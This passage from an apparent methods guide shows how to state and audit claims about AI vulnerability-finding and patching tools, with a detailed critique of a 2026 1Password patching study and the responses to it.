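In the company's first test, its tool found 9 of 15 known flaws in five projects. Suppose that the projects were C libraries that read media files, each with three published memory errors, and that the company chose them because they were easy to build. The company could report the result in several ways.

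| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "Our tool finds 60 percent of the vulnerabilities in open-source software." |
| Supported claim | "In November 2026, with the model and settings listed below, our tool found 9 of 15 published memory errors in five C libraries that read media files. It found all three in two libraries and none in one. Three other reports matched no known flaw. We chose libraries that were easy to build, so we can't estimate the success rate on other programs." |
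| Empty disclaimer | "Our results may not generalize to other software, languages or models." |

The overclaim generalizes from 15 published memory errors to all vulnerabilities, and from five media libraries to all open-source software. It also omits the date and the model, so readers may still quote the figure years later.

The supported claim is longer, but readers can use it. It gives someone who maintains a C library for audio files some reason to try the tool, and it lets someone who runs a Java web application see that the test included nothing similar. The results by library also show that success varied widely even within this narrow group.

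The disclaimer is true, but it would be true of almost any study. Readers can't learn from it which differences matter or whether the tool would do better or worse elsewhere, so the company could print it below the overclaim without changing either.

A more useful limitation would be: "The tool confirms a flaw by making the program crash, so we expect it to overlook most missing permission checks." This gives a reason and predicts where the tool will do worse, so somebody could test it and find it wrong.

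### Predicting the next targets

The strongest test of an argument for generalization is to predict the results on new targets before running the tool on them. Once evaluators have seen the results, they can usually find an explanation that fits. Trad and colleagues did not predict the results on their second dataset, so they had set no standard for whether a nine-point fall should count for or against VulnLens.

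Suppose the company believes that its tool works when a flaw causes a crash, while a sceptic believes that it works only on small programs. The five original libraries were all small and all had memory errors, so the results of the first test fit both explanations. The company needs new targets for which the two explanations predict different results, such as large programs with memory errors and small programs with missing permission checks.

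The company asks an outsider to choose four programs, each with 20 known flaws. The explanations disagree about three of them. The fourth, a small C program with memory errors, checks whether the first result repeats. Both sides publish their forecasts before the test. For comparison, the outsider adds a simple forecast that the tool will find 60 percent of the flaws everywhere, as it did in the first test. These are invented results, in percent of flaws found:

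| New target | Crash explanation | Size explanation | Old average | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large C program, memory errors | 70 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Small C program, memory errors | 80 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Large web application, missing permission checks | 10 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Small web application, missing permission checks | 10 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Average error | 7.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | |

Predictions based on the crash explanation were off by an average of 7.5 points, far less than those based on the alternatives. Predictions based on the size explanation were less accurate than repeating the old average. The company now has a reason to expect good results on other large C programs with memory errors, even though the original test included no large programs. Four targets are still too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

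More detailed forecasts make a small test more demanding. Flyvbjerg quotes Campbell's observation that a good theory of one case leads to expectations about dozens of other details, and that a careful researcher drops the theory unless most of them are right. The company could also predict which kinds of false alarm the tool will raise, or which flaws it will find only after many attempts. A very wide forecast, such as "between 10 and 90 percent", would support very little because it would be almost impossible to get wrong.

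The company also has to publish the forecasts that fail. If the tool had found most of the missing permission checks, the crash explanation would have been wrong, and the company would have lost its reason to expect poor results on web applications.

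## A worked audit: one patching study on six vulnerabilities

The study mentioned earlier, with 6,080 patching attempts on six targets, comes from the password manager company 1Password. In August 2026, 1Password announced that two leading models produced clean fixes in only 26 percent of attempts. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the same patches and reported that 86 percent of those from trials it considered fair blocked the exploit. Neither figure is a general success rate for AI patching. Because 1Password published its patches and software, critics could check much of the work, and it is possible to estimate how much several of the problems matter.

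### Six flaws and 6,480 attempts

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet set five rules for choosing vulnerabilities. Each had to be in open-source software, cause serious harm, have an official fix, and be recent enough that the models probably hadn't seen it in training. The official fix also had to make non-trivial changes to several files, functions or code paths.

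| Target | What an attacker can do | Disclosed in 2026 | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spring AI, a Java framework | Run code without logging in | March 26 | 9.8 |
| ActiveMQ, a message server | Run code after logging in | April 7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code through hidden instructions to the model | April 23 | 10.0 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | April 29 | 7.8 |
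| Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox | May 12 | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | May 12 | 9.8 |

The models were GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style, in how much information they gave, and in whether that information was correct. Each prompt ran in three environments: one where the agent wrote its patch in one go, one where it revised the patch with the help of a validator, and one where it explored freely. With 20 attempts per combination, each model produced 9 × 3 × 20 = 540 patches per flaw, for a total of 6,480.

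An automated check read the transcripts for signs that an agent had looked up the official fix. It flagged 400 attempts, which the researchers excluded. Each model then graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other model's, and the published rates average the two sets of grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

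| Outcome | Share |
|---|---:|
| Fixes the flaw and keeps the program's behaviour (clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw, adds a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Excluding the 400 attempts makes little difference to the clean-fix rate, which would be 24 percent if they had all counted as failures and 31 percent if they had all counted as clean fixes.

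1Password describes more than a third of the patches in the top two rows as fragile, because they block the route to the dangerous code but leave that code in place. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to an evaluator that can run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack, but a sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

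### An average of good and bad advice

When the prompts contained only vetted, correct information about the flaw and its fix, 31 percent of patches were clean, compared with 15 percent when the prompts contained errors about the cause of the flaw or the direction of the fix.

In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (2026), Trail of Bits objects that two of the prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix, and that these account for 22 percent of the data. If the 15 percent refers to those two prompts, the other seven must have averaged about 29 percent:

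0.22 × 15 + 0.78 × 29 ≈ 26

The study would therefore have reported about 29 percent with no wrong advice and about 22 percent with wrong advice in half the prompts. Testing bad advice is reasonable, since bug reports are sometimes wrong, but the right weight depends on how often that happens in practice, which can't be inferred from nine prompts. Still, removing the prompts with wrong advice raises the result by only about three points.

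### Complex flaws and default settings

Hoodlet explained in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team wanted severe flaws because defenders need to fix those quickly and might use an LLM to do so. That is a good reason to care about these six flaws, but it doesn't make them typical of the flaws developers fix every day, most of which probably need smaller changes.

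According to Trail of Bits, the clean-fix rate ranged from 3 to 60 percent across the six flaws. The average of the six rates has a standard error of about nine points, the same precision that about 24 independent attempts would give. With six values, the 95 percent interval for the average runs from roughly 3 to 49 percent. Even this interval assumes that the six flaws were drawn at random from a larger group of complex flaws, which they were not.

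People often left out the restriction to complex flaws when they reported the result. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the web page of the research unit that ran the study, gives the failure rate as 54 percent "of AI-generated patches". CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* makes the same generalisation in its headline. It also gives the success rate as 47 percent, close to the 46.1 percent you get if you count patches that wrongly changed behaviour as successes. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, keeps the restriction and emphasises the word "complex".

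GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 at high effort, the default settings of the two tools. Results at these settings can support a claim about ordinary use, but not about the most the models can do. Higher effort helped GLM-5.1 on SWE-Test, so it could matter here too. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Rerunning one prompt in one environment at the highest effort, for every flaw and both models, would take 240 attempts, or about $600 at those prices. Even at several times that cost, the check would have been affordable.

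### Models as graders

Davi Ottenheimer attacks the study's grading in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. The graders were the models under test, so they could easily miss their own mistakes. He adds that the grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time, and concludes that the graders "were wrong one time in three".

That conclusion needs some qualification, because 65.9 percent is the rate of exact agreement on a five-way classification when models graded their own patches. Trail of Bits notes that agreement was 87.7 percent on whether the original flaw was gone and 70.5 percent on whether the patch had introduced new bugs. The two models also assigned different outcomes to 36.8 percent of the same patches, so the choice of grader matters.

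More importantly, the grading errors found for Copy Fail made the patches look safer than they were. The official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, a calculation that is one too high or too low, and the kernel's developers corrected it in the next commit. The graders' reference included the error but not the correction. The researchers later found 248 patches with the same error, of which the graders had caught 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5 to about 8.2 percent. If the graders had called all 224 clean, correcting those grades would lower the clean-fix rate from 26.0 to 22.3 percent.

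Chrome could use a piece of memory after releasing it. About 40 percent of the patches that had the right overall design only moved this mistake to another function, and the graders accepted many of them as clean.

Trail of Bits also found that the grader erred in the opposite direction in 8 percent of the ActiveMQ verdicts, marking an intended change in behaviour as a mistake. ActiveMQ contributed at most 1,080 patches, so correcting those verdicts would add no more than 1.4 percentage points to the clean-fix rate.

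Most of the documented grading errors therefore inflate the models' scores. They are a reason to doubt the precision of the 26.0 percent figure, but they aren't evidence that the true rate was higher.

Ottenheimer calls the study disinformation because the researchers knew about these errors and still led with the 26 percent figure. Leaving the errors out of the announcement was a serious fault of presentation. But the researchers documented them in the paper and released the data that others used to check them, so the evidence that they intended to deceive is weak.

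Ottenheimer also quotes a fix rate of 65.0 percent with correct guidance and 15.2 percent with wrong guidance, while 1Password gives 31 and 15 percent. The two rates for correct guidance can't both be for the same prompts and outcome, so anyone who quotes the effect of wrong guidance should specify which comparison they mean.

### Why 26 and 86 percent can both be right

Trail of Bits has a stake in this dispute. It is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme in which its engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) in the first week, 37 of which the projects had already merged. 1Password's paper, which tested an OpenAI model, criticises two of the programme's patches. Trail of Bits discloses its role and accepts the criticism of one of them, its patch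 for the web server freenginx. That patch left one vulnerable path open and introduced a new crash. Suha Hussain's *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) reports that the 1Password paper's three authors all came from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work.

Besides the wrong-fix prompts, Trail of Bits objects to the environment in which agents couldn't build or run any code. That environment makes up 36 percent of the data rather than a third because almost all the attempts flagged for look-up and dropped came from the other two environments. Trail of Bits removed the attempts that used wrong-fix prompts and those from the environment without code execution. Of the remaining 3,067 patches, 2,634 stopped the supplied exploit.

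| | 1Password | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080 | 3,067 |
| Conditions | All prompts and environments | The agent could run code, and no prompt asked for the wrong fix |
| Meaning of success | Every known route to the flaw is closed and behaviour is intact | The supplied exploit no longer works |
| Evidence | Grades from two models | Recorded test results |
| Rate | 26% | 86% |

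The different conditions explain only part of the gap. The graders judged about 1,580 of the 6,080 patches clean. Even if all of those were among the 3,067 that Trail of Bits kept, only 52 percent of the kept patches would be clean fixes. So if the grades are roughly right, at least 34 of the 86 percentage points come from patches that blocked the exploit without being clean fixes.

PatchBench showed a similar gap between stopping one exploit and fully repairing a flaw. Trail of Bits itself says that blocking the exploit does not prove the flaw is fully repaired, so the 86 percent figure can't replace the 26 percent figure as a measure of correct patches.

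The study's instructions may have widened the gap. When agents had a PoC, the researchers told them to stop once the patch blocked it, but the graders looked for other routes to the flaw. Some agents may have failed because they followed the instruction. Telling agents to close every route would show how many can do it.

### No human baseline

Without results from human developers on the same flaws, we can't tell from the 26 percent whether models patch worse than people. Ottenheimer points out that the first human fixes for Copy Fail and freenginx were both defective and calls this a human success rate of "zero for two". But two known failures can't give a success rate, because they leave out the official fixes for the other five targets. Freenginx also wasn't one of the six.

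Trail of Bits has much more data, from a review of developers' first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 of its security assessments. It found that 283 of those fixes (12.5 percent) did not fully resolve the problem. The developers maintained the software, had detailed reports, and knew that experts would check their work. The vulnerabilities were not selected for needing complex fixes. Some developers corrected a bad patch informally before the review, so the records may miss some failures. Trail of Bits acknowledges that a direct comparison with agents would require giving agents and developers the same tasks and working conditions.

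The freenginx case shows why such a comparison would be useful. The project's maintainer rejected the Trail of Bits patch and wrote another, which closed all the vulnerable paths but introduced the same crash. Someone who saw only the agent's patch might have blamed the crash on a weakness specific to AI.

Trail of Bits also reports on 186 pull requests from Patch the Planet that maintainers had merged or closed by mid-September. Maintainers merged 126 and accepted the original security fix in 91 of those. The 91 make up 72 percent of the merged requests but 49 percent of all 186, although other work superseded many of the closed ones. Engineers directed the agents and checked their patches, so these results measure agents and experts together.

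METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how to build a human baseline into a study. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes. If they accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, the model would score 50 percent relative to that baseline. 1Password could similarly ask experienced engineers to patch the same six flaws with the same information, and have reviewers grade all the patches without knowing who wrote them.

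### 1Password's reply and revisions

Hussain criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper claims there is "very little prior work" in its area, yet it doesn't cite AutoPatchBench or *Chasing Shadows*, a review of pitfalls by Evertz and colleagues. Its main diagram lacks the asterisks described in the caption, and it rounds 2.8 to "roughly 4". It also calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". These faults don't change the 26 percent figure, but Evertz and colleagues had already warned about model-generated labels and the effect of prompts. Hussain asked 1Password for a correction or a retraction.

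1Password updated its web page on October 26. The new title refers to information quality and to "complex, novel vulnerabilities". Ottenheimer had complained that the original title omitted the word "complex". The page attributes the 26 percent to prompts of mixed correctness and notes that results varied widely between flaws.

1Password says it wanted to model plausible constraints on developers, including default settings, cost limits and wrong guidance. It accepts feedback that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. Its next question is whether stronger verification would change the outcomes. The headline figures haven't changed since August, and the page doesn't discuss how often the graders disagreed with human reviewers. Hoodlet was an author of the August paper but not of the October updates.

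The hypothesis differs between the paper and the revised page. Mierczuk and colleagues write that when they began on May 20, they expected AI to fail to fix a novel vulnerability, or to add a new one, more than 30 percent of the time. On the revised page, 1Password says it expected a success rate above 67 percent, counting only full repairs that left behaviour intact. The observed 53.9 percent agrees with the paper's hypothesis, but the 26.0 percent contradicts the page's.

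Both versions would have been correct if 68 percent of patches had been clean and the rest had failed, so they are not strict opposites. The page doesn't explain the difference. Both versions describe the outcome as worse than the researchers had expected, and SecurityBrief UK reported the same in August. A hypothesis published before the first run would have removed the ambiguity.

### Threats and repairs

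| Threat | Evidence | Effect on the claim | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few targets, chosen for complex fixes | Clean-fix rates from 3 to 60 percent | The average doesn't apply to ordinary flaws and is imprecise even for complex ones | Draw more flaws at random within levels of complexity and report each one |
| Arbitrary mix of prompts | 31 percent with correct guidance, 15 percent with incorrect guidance | The headline changes with the share of bad advice | Report good and bad advice separately |
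| No testing in one environment | 36 percent of the data | The result probably understates agents that can test their patches | Report each environment separately |
| Conflict between instructions and grading | Agents had to stop once the supplied exploit failed | Some failures may reflect obedience | Tell agents to close every route |
| Default reasoning effort | Medium for GPT-5.5, high for Opus 4.8 | The result doesn't show the models' best performance | Repeat a subset at the highest setting |
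| Grading by the tested models | 65.9 percent exact agreement with people | The rate is uncertain and probably too high | Have experts grade a random sample blind and correct the rates |
| Faulty reference fix for Linux | Graders missed 224 of 248 repeated errors | The study undercounts new vulnerabilities | Use the corrected fix and grade again |
| No human baseline | Nobody patched the same flaws under the same conditions | The study can't rank models against developers | Give engineers the same tasks |

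1Password could fix several of these problems using the patches it already has, but a claim about patching in general would require testing new flaws. The existing evidence supports a statement like this: "In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at default settings often wrote patches that blocked a supplied exploit but did not cleanly repair the flaw. We tested six severe, recent flaws with complex fixes. The same two models judged the patches. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3 to 60 percent across the flaws and were lower when we gave the models wrong advice."
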